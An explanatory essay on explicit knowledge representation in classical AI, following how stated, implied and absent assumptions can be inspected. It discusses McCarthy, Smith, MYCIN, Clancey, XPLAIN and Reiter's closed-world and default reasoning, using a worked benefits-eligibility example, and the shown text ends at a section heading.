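# Explicit knowledge representation and the inspection of an AI system's assumptions

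## What it means for an AI system to hold knowledge explicitly

A knowledge representation is a set of symbols with defined meanings that stand for facts about the world and that a computer program uses to reason. Designers have planned AI systems around such symbols since the late 1950s. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which gave advice in narrow fields such as medical diagnosis, used rules that human specialists supplied. Hospitals, public offices and search companies still run similar systems. Because people can read the statements in such a system, they may be able to check what its conclusions rest on. This check will be incomplete if some of the assumptions behind a conclusion are not among the statements, as may be the case.

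### Facts, rules and the procedure that uses them

The stored statements of such a system form its knowledge base. Here is a very small one, of the sort a benefits office might keep:

```
resident(ana)
monthly_income(ana, 900)
eligible(X) if resident(X), monthly_income(X, M), M < 1000,
               and X owns no property
```

The top two lines are the facts that Ana is resident and that her income is 900 a month. The rest is a rule, in which X stands for any person and M for that person's income. A person is eligible for the benefit if they are resident, have an income under 1,000 a month and own no property. The knowledge base contains nothing about whether Ana owns property.

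*Knowledge Base 1*, a tutorial page for the programming language Prolog, explains facts as statements of what is unconditionally true in the domain of interest. Once it is in the knowledge base, a figure that a clerk copied from an old payslip therefore has the same standing as one that three people checked yesterday.

An inference procedure is the program that derives new statements from the stored ones. To determine whether Ana is eligible, it substitutes "ana" for X and checks the rule's conditions one at a time. The procedure contains nothing specific to benefits, so the same program could apply rules about blood infections.

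Larger systems usually add an ontology, a formal account of a domain's classes and relations and the constraints on them. Noy's tutorial slides *Ontology Development 101* list the usual contents as concepts, their properties, constraints on those properties, and individuals. An ontology for the benefits office might specify that every applicant is a person and that a person has exactly one date of birth. A knowledge graph is a knowledge base of subject-relation-object statements, such as "Marseilles, located in, France", often paired with an ontology. The meaning of its relations separates it from a mere diagram of dots and arrows. In family records, for example, a chain of "parent of" links can never lead back to its starting point, because no one is their own ancestor, whereas a bare graph may contain any loop.

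A program can also work without explicit statements of what it knows. Brachman and Levesque's lecture slides *KR & R* (2005) compare two small programs that name the colours of things. The first has a direct instruction for each thing: for snow, print "white"; for grass, print "green"; for the sky, print "yellow". The second has one general instruction, to look up a thing's colour and print it, and a separate list of statements: snow is white, the sky is yellow, grass consists of vegetation, vegetation is green, and a thing has the colour of what it is made of. Both programs give the same three answers, and an observer could describe either as knowing some colours, but only the second has a knowledge base.

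With so few lines, the mistake about the sky is about equally easy to find in both. But the list also gives a reason why grass comes out green, and a reader can challenge that reason, since a painted door does not have the colour of wood. The direct instructions do not state that assumption. The difference in convenience also grows in programs of realistic size. Noy and McGuinness, in the written guide behind Noy's slides, warn that assumptions about the world in program code are hard to find, understand and change, especially for people who do not program.

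A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the training examples. Nobody assigns a meaning to an individual weight beforehand, and an answer about the colour of grass generally depends on many weights together. Researchers need experiments to look for traces of a concept inside a trained network.

### McCarthy's case for telling a program things

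*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), written for a symposium at Teddington, England, in late 1958, made an early case for explicit statements. It describes the "advice taker", a program not yet built, which was to draw conclusions from sentences in a formal language and act on some of them. McCarthy started from the observation that people instruct computers mainly with commands, but instruct one another mainly by describing the situation and adding a few commands about what they want.

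McCarthy granted that commands have advantages. A machine carries out a ready-made procedure faster, and the programmer need not assume that the machine already holds any knowledge. Descriptions, however, combine with what is already in memory and have logical consequences that nobody has to spell out. Their meaning depends less on their order, so an instructor can add an afterthought. The instructor also needs to know less about the current state of the system. McCarthy concluded that people would be able to improve the advice taker's behaviour merely by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of its program.

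He contrasted this with ordinary programs and with the "nerve nets" of his day, the ancestors of current neural networks. Both could in principle produce any behaviour, but he saw two difficulties. Interesting behaviours were extremely rare among the possible ones, and a small, meaningful change in behaviour did not correspond to any small change in the net or the code. Modern training methods have largely resolved the first difficulty, since networks now learn very abstract things. The second remains more of a concern. With the benefits rule, by contrast, an official can change the income limit by editing one number and can see that it is the right one.

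McCarthy's example is a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. Five facts place the desk and the car at home, and the home and the airport in the same county. One premise makes "at" transitive, so if the desk is at home and home is in the county, the desk is in the county. Under other rules, the man can walk between any two spots in a walkable place and drive between any two in a drivable one. The program was to deduce from these and a few more premises that the man should walk to his car.

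The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked the example in the discussion that followed. He objected that if "at" means something like "in the immediate neighbourhood of", then it is not transitive, or else everything would be in the neighbourhood of everything. He also said that the premises leave out the time of day, the distance, the speed of the car, and the chance that a taxi would be cheaper. McCarthy answered that "at" was only a convenient label for the relation between a place and a larger place around it, and that he had not offered the example as a practical solution. He wrote that the logic "is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed".

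The exchange is decent evidence for McCarthy's position. Bar-Hillel could dispute the transitivity of "at" because it was written as a separate premise. He found the missing clock differently, by thinking about what catching a plane involves. He also asked how the program would pick the relevant premises out of millions, a question McCarthy had left largely open. McCarthy thought any intelligence the advice taker had would lie in that selection, not in the deduction. He hoped to write the selection methods as sentences too, but the paper only sketches them.

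### Smith's two conditions

By the early 1980s many researchers took it for granted that an intelligent program must contain something like a knowledge base. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, gave that belief a name, the knowledge representation hypothesis, and an exact form. According to the hypothesis, any mechanical process that behaves intelligently has structural ingredients that meet two conditions:

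- Outside observers naturally take the ingredients as an account, in the form of propositions, of the knowledge that the whole process exhibits.
- Apart from any such reading, the same ingredients play a "formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows that knowledge.

Smith gives the example of a process that observers would credit with knowing that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. If the hypothesis is right, some ingredient of the process represents that proposition and causes the process to give the answers about dinosaur habitats and extinction that led people to credit it with the knowledge. "Formal" means that the machinery responds only to the shape of the symbols, while people supply their meaning. For example, when an interpreter for the language LISP works out 2 + 3 and returns 5, its operation doesn't depend on the numeral 2 denoting the number two.

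A system can meet either condition without the other. Suppose the benefits office publicly displays its rule with the limit of 1,000, but the program that issues decisions has an older limit of 800 in its code. Anyone can read the displayed rule, but it plays no part in the decision to refuse Ana. Out-of-date comments in source code are a common example of the same problem. A neural network is the reverse case. Its weights cause its behaviour, since different weights would give different outputs, but an observer would not naturally read them as a list of propositions. An inspector can learn from a system's text why it behaves as it does only if the same structures meet both conditions.

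Smith distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, that knowing must involve such structures, from a weak one, that it is possible to build something that knows in this way. He saw no reason to accept the strong version and was also sceptical of the weak one. The abilities of current neural networks make the strong version harder to believe, unless patterns inside the networks count as the required structures. The two conditions are a useful test of a particular system whether or not the hypothesis is true of intelligence in general.

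Smith also argued that a process made of representations does not automatically have access to them. The benefits program could contain a readable rule and still be unable to report that it had used the rule, unless someone built that ability separately.

### Five roles of a representation

Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, identified five roles that a representation plays. Most basically, it is a surrogate inside the machine for things outside it, which lets a program work out the consequences of an action without taking it. It is also a set of ontological commitments, or decisions about the terms in which to describe the world. For example, engineers often treat an electronic circuit as separate components with signals that pass between them instantly. This description is useful, but it leaves out the finite speed of the signals, which matters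 in some problems.

These commitments build up in layers. Davis and colleagues illustrate this with INTERNIST, a diagnostic program. Its designers first chose to describe medicine through typical cases. They then chose to describe typical cases of diseases, sorted by organ system, and finally had to decide which conditions counted as diseases. The paper mentions alcoholism, homosexuality and chronic fatigue syndrome as conditions whose status as diseases is contentious. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, instead treated medicine as a collection of rules linking symptoms to diseases. Each knowledge base contains the entries its designers chose, but not the alternatives they passed over.

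Third, a representation is a partial theory of intelligent reasoning. It determines which inferences are allowed and often which of those are worth making. Classical logic allows only conclusions that must be true if the premises are, but it doesn't specify which ones to draw. For example, a system could infer "A and A" from "A", then "A and A and A", without end. Guidance on which inferences to make must come from elsewhere, and Davis and colleagues point out that if programmers build it into the deduction machinery, it isn't visible in the statements.

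The remaining roles are practical. A representation is a medium for efficient computation, because a program must get its answers in reasonable time, and a medium of human expression, because people use it to tell the machine about the world. Davis and colleagues insist that a language for people should be easy to use. If a formalism can express something only very awkwardly, its users may never express it. This seems likely to leave gaps in the system's knowledge even when its users know the subject well.

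Their best-known argument, which follows from the surrogate role, is that some wrong conclusions are unavoidable. Only the object itself represents the object with complete accuracy. Any stand-in for a natural thing therefore omits something, probably simplifies, and may add features the thing lacks. Sound inference from a false premise can still produce a false conclusion, so a program that reasons long enough and broadly enough about the natural world will eventually get something wrong, however careful its logic. Mathematical objects are an exception, since a machine can represent them exactly.

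The argument skips a step, because omission alone does not produce error. Sound inference from true statements yields only true conclusions, however much those statements leave out. Errors arise when the program treats a simplification in its knowledge base as exact, like the instant signals in the circuit, or draws a conclusion from the fact that something is missing. Both are so common in practice that the argument's conclusion still holds, at least for systems of broad scope. For one narrow task, Davis and colleagues allow that a well-chosen representation may reduce the error to very little, or perhaps to none.

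### Stated, implied and absent assumptions

An encoded assumption is a claim about the world that a system's conclusions depend on, whether or not anyone has written it down as a statement. A system can still reach some right answers from a false assumption, which is one reason such errors can last a long time. Bar-Hillel remarked at Teddington that people quite often reach right conclusions from false premises.

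Some assumptions are stated, such as Ana's income of 900 and the transitivity of "at". A reader can point to the line that states one and dispute the assumption.

Other assumptions are implied by the lines taken together, though no single line states them. The benefits rule compares M with 1,000, which makes sense only if both figures are for the same kind of money over the same period. A system can have very many implied assumptions. McCarthy explained in his reply to Bar-Hillel that he had deliberately not listed which places one can drive between, because n places in the county would need n(n − 1)/2 separate statements. His single rule about driving covers them all. With 200 places, a reader who approves that rule approves 19,900 claims, including any false ones, such as a claim that one can drive to an island with no bridge.

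An assumption is absent if nothing in the knowledge base relates to it, as with the time of the flight in McCarthy's example. Readers cannot find it by studying the statements alone and have to know something about the world. The textbook chapter *Representing facts* explains that authors miss these assumptions because some knowledge is so obvious to people that they do not realise the computer lacks it. Smith had a similar experience with his own software. He got a working version of his language 3-LISP in a few weeks, then spent the rest of the year explaining in English why he had designed it that way. The ideas that unified the program were often not in its code.

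Ana's case is small enough to go through completely.

| Matter | What a reader can see | What a reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Residence | The knowledge base lists Ana as resident | What counts as residence, and who checked it |
| Income | 900 a month, below the limit of 1,000 | Whether the figure is before or after tax, how old it is, who entered it |
| The rule | Three conditions; age, savings and household size play no part | Whether the rule matches the regulation behind it |
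| Property | The rule has a condition about property, and Ana has no property record | Whether she owns any, and whether anyone has looked |
| The answer | The statements that the procedure has to work from | What the procedure does when a record is missing |

Ana's result depends on the bottom row. An inference procedure will find her eligible if it treats a missing record as proof that she owns no property, but not if it leaves the question open.

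## What if-then rules and names leave unsaid

Ana's rule has three conditions, and a reader can take it in at a glance. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, had about 400 rules. The group had noticed that physicians tended to reject programs that gave conclusions without justifying them. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the group therefore required from the start that MYCIN be able to explain its advice.

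The group first tried to store the medical knowledge as a network of labelled links between concepts, but had trouble fitting even a page or two of a textbook into it. Its specialists could not list everything they knew, but they could justify a decision about a particular difficult patient. The group turned each justification into a separate rule, and the specialists could easily read and criticise the rules.

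### MYCIN's rules and its answers to WHY

One of the rules, in simplified English, is the steroids rule:

```
RULE 543
IF    the infection is meningitis, and
      the only evidence so far is circumstantial, and
      the infection is bacterial, and
      the patient is receiving corticosteroids
THEN  the cause may be E. coli (.4), Klebsiella (.2)
      or Pseudomonas (.1)
```

The figures in brackets are certainty factors, which express how strongly the conditions support each conclusion. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 study of MYCIN, Clancey found that the figures in rules about causes generally mix likelihood with how important it is to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment, so .4 is not necessarily a rough probability. A high figure could mean that a cause is common or that it is dangerous to miss, and the rule does not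 show which.

MYCIN reasons backwards from a goal. To identify the organism causing an infection, it collects every rule whose conclusion concerns the organism's identity and checks the conditions of those rules. Each unsettled condition becomes a new goal with its own rules. If no rule can settle a condition, MYCIN prompts the physician for the answer.

In one consultation, MYCIN prompted the physician to say whether a patient called J. Smith was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The physician typed WHY. MYCIN printed the reason, which was to help determine whether Smith was immunosuppressed, along with a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. A second WHY produced a rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids, and a third led to the steroids rule. The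 physician then answered no to the original question. When the physician later asked HOW MYCIN had concluded that Smith had not received steroids, it displayed the rule it had used and the question behind it.

The rule about immunosuppression amounts to a claim that everyone who has received corticosteroids is immunosuppressed. MYCIN used it to record a fact about Smith's medication without asking about medication. A physician who thinks the claim is too strong can see which line to dispute.

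In MYCIN, WHY always meant "Which rule needs this information, and what does that rule draw a conclusion about?" Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, pointed out that the program lacked the knowledge to answer the question in other senses. For example, it could not tell a physician why a rule was correct.

### What Clancey could not find in the rules

William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and later built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He expected this to be fairly simple engineering. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of the study, Clancey (1982) describes his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

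One of MYCIN's rules is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that this was the first rule to puzzle him, because he knew what all the words meant but could not see why it was correct. The reason, which is not in the rule, is that tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, which people do not want. A physician who knows this also knows when to break the rule, since discoloured teeth are better than death from an infection that no other available drug will treat. The rule therefore assumes that there is some alternative to tetracycline. Clancey's later accounts give the age limit as seven, and the rule alone provides no basis for choosing between seven and eight.

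Under another rule, if a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, then the cause may be the bacterium *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (.3) or *E. coli* (.2). Only alcoholism is evidence for these bacteria, though a reader could easily think that age is too. The age condition stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, on the assumption that children aren't.

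Because the age condition comes before the one about alcoholism, MYCIN does not ask about a young patient's drinking. The age condition also prevents the rule from applying to a 16-year-old who does drink heavily, and it would do so wherever it appeared in the rule. The trace of such a case would correctly show that the age condition failed, but it would not include the social assumption behind that condition.

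The opposite mistake is also possible. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes a student who reasonably suggested the bacterium *Neisseria* because the patient was 34. GUIDON replied that the patient's age was not evidence for this, although MYCIN had a rule connecting *Neisseria* with ages between 15 and 55. MYCIN had not yet determined whether the rule's other conditions held, and nothing in the rule marked age as the condition that mattered.

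The order of the rules also causes confusion. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal by number, and the numbers only reflect when someone typed in each rule, so the order of its questions does too. In one consultation it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, infection in hospital, an inflamed epiglottis, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. The questions about alcohol and the spleen both concerned the same bacterium, but three others came between them. MYCIN tries every relevant rule anyway, so the order mostly affects the questions and not the conclusions. But the order of conditions within a rule often reflects a specialist's plan, while the order of the rules is an accident, and a reader can't tell the difference from the listing.

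The effect of the order of a rule's conditions can also depend on the program that runs the rule. The group later added a preview step to MYCIN that checks all of a rule's conditions for any already established as false. If a patient's recorded age makes the age condition in the alcoholism rule false, this step rejects the rule wherever that condition appears in it.

Finally, MYCIN's knowledge base does not state that E. coli is a bacterium. The steroids rule names three bacteria, and another rule names the same three for patients with a very low white blood cell count. A specialist would see that steroids and a low count both weaken a patient's defences, and that all three bacteria are gram-negative rods, some of which normally live in the body and can cause an infection when those defences are weak. The rules give only the lists, not the reasons for them, so a reader without this knowledge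 would have no basis for asking whether a fourth bacterium belongs on them.

### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. Strategy is the plan for what to consider and when. Structure is the categories and relations that organise the facts of the domain, such as kinds of bacteria or common and unusual causes. Support is the reason a rule is correct. For the steroids rule, the three kinds are as follows.

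| Kind | What a specialist could say | What MYCIN had |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Look for facts that would widen the list of possible causes | The order of rules and conditions |
| Structure | Steroid treatment is one way to become a compromised host, and the three bacteria are gram-negative rods | A list of three names |
| Support | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria already in the body can cause an infection | At most a note in English |

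The last entry qualifies Clancey's claim that the reasons for MYCIN's rules lay outside the rule base. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the group gave rules extra fields for the author's name, references to the literature and, for certain complicated rules, a written justification. These notes could help a reader, but MYCIN did not reason with them. They therefore met only one of Smith's two conditions, since they could be read as knowledge but played no part in producing the advice. The order of a rule's conditions did affect the advice, but it could not be read as knowledge.

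MYCIN gave good advice without any of this knowledge, but the gap mattered more when people wanted to teach from the rules, change them or judge whether they covered a new situation. Clancey's example is an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, where unusual winds had carried the organism to people who had not visited its home in the San Joaquin Valley. Explaining these cases requires knowing how the disease spreads, which a rule linking the disease to travel leaves out.

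To supply the strategy and structure, Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as a new program, NEOMYCIN. They spent many hours with the people who had written the rules, working out what each condition was for. NEOMYCIN keeps its diagnostic procedure separate from its medical facts. The procedure consists of rules without medical terms, such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them". If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up its unusual causes in the knowledge base, finds entries such as gram-negative rods and *Listeria*, and considers each in turn. When a user types WHY, the program can then explain its plan, for example that it is testing a particular hypothesis.

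NEOMYCIN did not supply the support, and some of its strategy was still implicit. For instance, only the order of its rules encoded the preference for alternatives at the same level of the disease classification over more specific ones. The team also tried writing the procedure's interpreter as logical rules. Clancey reports that this made NEOMYCIN about ten times slower and the procedure too obscure to read or maintain, so making a system more explicit can apparently also make it less readable.

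William Swartout's program XPLAIN dealt mainly with support, the reasons that justify a rule. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* compares the usual expert system to a cake recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout's example was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. An older version could report that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75 because a patient's calcium was high, but not why calcium mattered. Medical students and fellows who tried the program in 1979 asked for such reasons. One wanted to know why it recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery.

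XPLAIN has an automatic programmer that writes the advice program from two sets of statements. The first, the domain model, contains causal facts, such as that low potassium and a high level of the drug digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from the heart's normal pacemaker, which may lead to a dangerous rhythm. The second contains principles about what to do, such as that if a finding makes a drug's harmful effect worse, a patient with that finding should get less of the drug. The automatic programmer looks in the model for findings that fit this principle, such as low potassium and high calcium, writes a check for each, and records how it did so. When a user asks why the program needs a potassium level, XPLAIN uses this record to print the causal chain and the resulting decision to reduce the dose.

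This is an improvement on explanatory text that a programmer writes separately, which can easily stop matching the code. But the model gives no reasons for the causal facts it contains. And in Swartout's sample dialogue, XPLAIN justifies reducing the dose but not the size of the reduction.

It is also unclear where a full justification would stop. Clancey noted that an explanation of the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons only slowly and tentatively. Some popular reasons are wrong. Medical students learned to think of bacteria "eating glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited this explanation, but the sign remains useful, so a student who rejected the rule along with the explanation would have been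 mistaken.

Clancey originally thought of support as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he called it a design rationale, and thought that people could produce any number of rationales for or against a representation as circumstances changed. He suggested that a good rationale should record what was wrong with the previous version of the model when people used it. He still thought that the division into strategy, structure and support held up. I think his correction is sensible, but reasons can still help an inspector. A reader can learn from the story about teeth which facts to check and which patients might be exceptions, even though the story does not prove that the tetracycline rule is right.

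### McDermott's warning about names

Swartout's trials also revealed an ambiguity that XPLAIN did not address. The digitalis program asked whether a patient's renal function was stable, and one user did not know how to answer for a patient whose kidneys worked badly but were not getting worse.

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticises AI researchers for giving parts of a program names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, in a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023). A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" of whether it understands anything, and may mislead many people, including himself. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone is still convinced that it understands.

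The same test works on rules. Here is the alcoholism rule with a code in place of every name:

```
IF    G01 = G02 and G03 = G04 and G05 = G06
      and G07 > 17 and G08 = yes
THEN  G09 may be G10 (.3) or G11 (.2)
```

MYCIN could run this version and reach the same conclusions, as long as its questions and final advice were still in English. The rule keeps the number 17, the two certainty factors, the requirement that all five conditions hold, and its connections to other rules. For example, G11 stands for E. coli, so it also appears in the steroids rule, with a factor of .4. But a reader can no longer tell that G11 is a bacterium, and the rest of the knowledge base would not help, because that information always came from the reader. Even less can be recovered from the tetracycline rule, since "If G07 is less than 8, then not G12" could equally be a fairground's rule about who may go on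 a ride.

Readers can no longer see the social assumption about young people and alcohol either. Clancey could spot it because the words "age" and "alcoholic" reminded him of something he knew about the world. Names help people find assumptions, so it would be a mistake to publish rules in code. But readers may credit the program with the knowledge that a name calls up in their own minds. Experimenters have since used meaningless names in a similar way to test how much a system's reasoning depends on familiar words.

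In MYCIN, the meaning of G08 comes largely from the question that sets its value. The program asked whether the physician suspected a recent alcoholic history, but the rule's condition is that the patient is an alcoholic. Clancey simplified the English of his printed rules, so the wording may exaggerate the gap. Still, an inspector who reads only the rule will not learn whether the stored "yes" records the physician's suspicion or the patient's condition.

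### How much a richer language would fix

Most of these faults arguably come from MYCIN's rule language, which had no way to label the relation between two conditions. An author could not state that a white cell count is one component of a complete blood count. An author can easily state this in an ontology, and can also state that E. coli is a bacterium. If someone then replaced the names with codes, the ontology would still contain the statement that G11 is a kind of G40, and the same conclusions would follow from it.

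MYCIN's developers could have written the assumption behind the age condition as a separate rule. They did this for some similar relations but not consistently. For example, they included a rule that a patient who has had no surgery has had no cardiac surgery. A richer language would make it easier to write such assumptions separately, but developers could still leave them implicit in a condition if the system gave the right answers that way.

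Clancey later wondered whether a separate rule would be any more explicit, given that MYCIN does not understand what alcoholism is. It might not be more explicit for the program, but it clearly would be for an inspector. Clancey's example is the rule that a patient under 13 is probably not an alcoholic. When this assumption is a separate rule, someone can dispute, weaken or correct it in one place. Even if codes replaced the names, as in "if G07 is less than 13, then probably not G08", an inspector could still see that somebody had assumed a connection.

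Getting rid of implicit strategy altogether would be harder. NEOMYCIN turned much of MYCIN's hidden ordering into readable rules, but those rules also needed an order. Explicit conditions have drawbacks too. Suppose a program's rule is to ask general questions first, and its designers replace this with the exact circumstances in which it is a good idea, such as when the physician is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program now has to determine whether those conditions hold, and it may fail to ask general questions first in other situations where doing so would have helped.

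Clancey considered whether the designers could have rewritten the rules in terms of the causes behind them. He found that this often would not work, because physicians cannot directly confirm many of the causal steps. For instance, they usually infer from the diagnosis how a bacterium entered the body. He concluded that a system needs to hold the causal explanation in addition to the diagnostic rule, which means the two could disagree.

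The problem with names would exist in any language, because definitions in terms of other symbols eventually reach symbols that people must interpret for themselves. Those interpretations can also shift, as when authors attached new rules to the term "significance" in MYCIN and it came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a culture. The advice could remain correct while the term became vaguer. In his original study, Clancey treated this as a fault that a more principled representation would avoid, but by 1993 he thought it was inherent in how representations change.

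## Assumptions in the inference procedure and how to trace them

By writing or choosing the inference procedure, the programmers determined how the benefits office's program handles Ana's missing property record. No fact or rule in the knowledge base determines this, so an official who has approved every line of the knowledge base may not know that there was a choice.

*On Reasoning by Default*, by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter, argued that such choices were far more widespread in AI in the late 1970s than most researchers realised. One of its examples is a small classification in which dogs and cats are mammals, and mammals and reptiles are animate things. One kind of program follows the links upward from "dog". It reaches "mammal" and "animate" but never "reptile", so it reports that the dog Fido is not a reptile. A theorem prover, which derives only what follows logically, can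 prove from the same classification that Fido is animate, but not that he isn't a reptile, because nothing in the classification rules out an animal that is both a mammal and a reptile. To prove that, it would need an added statement that the categories don't overlap. The link-following program needs no such statement because its code has the same effect.

### Closed and open worlds

Under the closed-world assumption, anything that the knowledge base does not contain, and that the program cannot derive from it, is false. Under the open-world assumption it is unknown. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, illustrate the difference with a knowledge base that lists only one of Marie Curie's citizenships:

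```
stored:  citizen_of(marie_curie, poland)
asked:   citizen_of(marie_curie, australia)?   closed: no   open: unknown
```

The closed-world answer is correct here. But the program would also answer "no" for France, which is wrong because Curie was a French citizen. Nothing in the knowledge base shows which of the two answers is wrong.

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the convention a formal definition. If KB is the set of stored statements, a closed-world program answers as though it had this larger set:

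KB ∪ { not P : P is a basic fact that KB does not prove }

A basic fact is a relation between named individuals, such as "a teaches B". Reiter's example has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and a list that shows only a and b teaching student B. If a user asks who does not teach B, a closed-world program returns c and d, while an open-world program returns nobody because the list might be incomplete.

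The convention saves writing because negative facts far outnumber positive ones. An airline timetable lists the flights that exist and leaves out all the pairs of cities with no flight between them. Reiter stressed that the convention presumes total knowledge of the subject, though he thought this reasonable in most applications. It is reasonable for a timetable because the airline decides which flights it runs. It is less reasonable for a benefits office's property records, because the office does not decide who owns property and hears about changes late or not at all. Imielinski (1999), reviewing Reiter's paper two decades later, credited this line of work with giving a precise form to the hidden assumptions behind database answers.

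The closed-world assumption can also contradict the knowledge base. Suppose a clerk records that Ana or her brother Ben owns a flat, without knowing which. The program cannot prove that Ana owns it, so it adds that she doesn't. It does the same for Ben, and the two additions together contradict the clerk's record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent knowledge base if every statement is a Horn clause, meaning that it contains at most one positive claim. But a Horn knowledge base cannot express "Ana or Ben owns the flat", so the clerk has to leave it out, and a closed-world program then concludes that neither of them owns it.

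Reiter also proved that purely negative statements, such as "nobody under 18 owns property", never change a closed-world answer from a consistent Horn knowledge base. They can still help catch a bad entry, but a reader who sees one could easily believe it affects the answers. Smith warns about this situation in his second condition.

### Failed proofs, names and defaults

Most programs put the closed world into practice through negation as failure. To establish "not P", the program tries to prove P, and if every attempt fails, it carries on as though P were false. The "not" in Prolog works like this:

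```
owns(ben, flat_12)
no_property(X) if not owns(X, anything)
```

The program finds that Ana has no property and that Ben has some. "Not" in the second line means "not provable", so a reader who takes it in the ordinary sense will think the rule is more cautious than it is. To establish that a statement is not provable, the program must try the rules that could prove it as well as check for a record. In one of Reiter's examples, a travel system assumes that a customer's home town is Palo Alto unless it can establish another. If a rule places people's homes where their employers are, the system must try that rule before it assumes Palo Alto. In an expressive enough language, the search for a proof may never end, because no general method can detect every case in which a statement has no proof.

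Another convention concerns names. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, lists the unique name assumption, that different names stand for different individuals, among three assumptions built into databases. Take these two lines:

```
child_of(mia, ana)
child_of(maria_lopez, ana)
```

If a system assumes that different names refer to different people, it infers that Ana has at least two children. Without that assumption, it can infer only that she has at least one, since Mia may be Maria's nickname, and Ana would receive less from a benefit that rises with a second child. OWL, the standard web language for ontologies, does not make the assumption. If an OWL ontology allows each person one birth mother and the data name two for Mia, a reasoner infers that both names belong to the same woman, unless someone has stated that they are different people. A system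 that assumes unique names reports a contradiction instead. If a clerk entered the second name by mistake, the OWL reasoner can therefore add a false statement where the other system would give a warning.

The other two assumptions on Reiter's list are the closed world assumption and domain closure. Under domain closure, no individuals exist beyond those in the database, so a program can conclude that everyone in Ana's household has a job if every listed member has one.

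A default rule draws a conclusion in the absence of information to the contrary:

```
bird(tweety)
flies(X) if bird(X), unless X is provably an exception
```

The program concludes that Tweety flies, and must withdraw this conclusion if the fact that Tweety is a penguin is added later. In ordinary logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion, a property called monotonicity. Reasoning with default rules or the closed-world assumption is not monotonic.

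Readers can see some defaults. In KRL, a representation language of the 1970s, the designer of a travel system could write Palo Alto beside "hometown" and mark it as a default. Other defaults are in the code, like the one behind the answer about Fido. Nearly every system needs a default that things stay as they were unless the program can derive otherwise, for example that a box stays where it is when someone paints it. In the benefits office, the program uses this default to assume that Ana's residence has not changed between the day a clerk checked it and the day of the decision.

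Defaults can also interfere with one another. Suppose one rule concludes that a child lives with his mother if the program cannot prove that he lives with his father, and another concludes that he lives with his father if the program cannot prove that he lives with his mother. Whichever rule runs first produces a conclusion that blocks the other, and a reader cannot tell from the rules which one that is. Reiter considered this dependence on order clearly unacceptable and wanted theories of defaults to give the same conclusions whatever order the rules run in.

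### Ana's case under each convention

Ana meets the rule's conditions on residence and income under either convention, because the stored facts settle both.

To check the property condition, a closed-world program tries to prove that Ana owns something. It finds no fact about her property and no rule that could supply one, so the proof fails. The program then treats "Ana owns no property" as true and concludes that she is eligible.

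An open-world program cannot prove that Ana owns property or that she doesn't, so it correctly draws no conclusion about her eligibility. The stored statements are all true in a situation where she owns no property and is eligible, and also in one where she owns a flat and is not eligible. Since an entailed statement must be true whenever the stored statements are, the knowledge base entails neither "Ana is eligible" nor "Ana is not eligible".

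| Question | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Does Ana own property? | No | Unknown |
| Is Ana eligible? | Yes | Unknown |
| Is she eligible after a clerk records a flat in her name? | No | Unknown |

An open-world program can't conclude from this rule that Ana is ineligible, because the rule gives one way to qualify and there could be others. Before it could refuse her, someone would have to state that people are eligible *only* if they meet these conditions. A closed-world program treats its failure to prove that Ana is eligible as proof that she isn't.

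The closed-world derivation depends on how the rule is written. In ordinary logic, Ana's rule means that a resident on a low income either is eligible or owns property, which is the same kind of "or" as the one about Ana, Ben and the flat. A program that applied Reiter's definition to everything at once would find no proof of either half, treat both as false and contradict the rule. Programs like Prolog avoid this by settling ownership first and eligibility afterwards, an order they take from the form of the rule. If the office had instead written "X owns property if X is resident, has an income under 1,000 and is not eligible", the rule would be equivalent in ordinary logic, but a Prolog program with only that rule would find no proof that Ana is eligible and would conclude that she owns property.

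A closed-world program can also refuse an applicant because a record is missing. Suppose the office had made the last condition "X has a certificate of no property". Ana has no certificate on file, so the program would refuse her. For each condition in a rule, an inspector therefore needs to know which answer a missing record produces.

### De Kleer's labels

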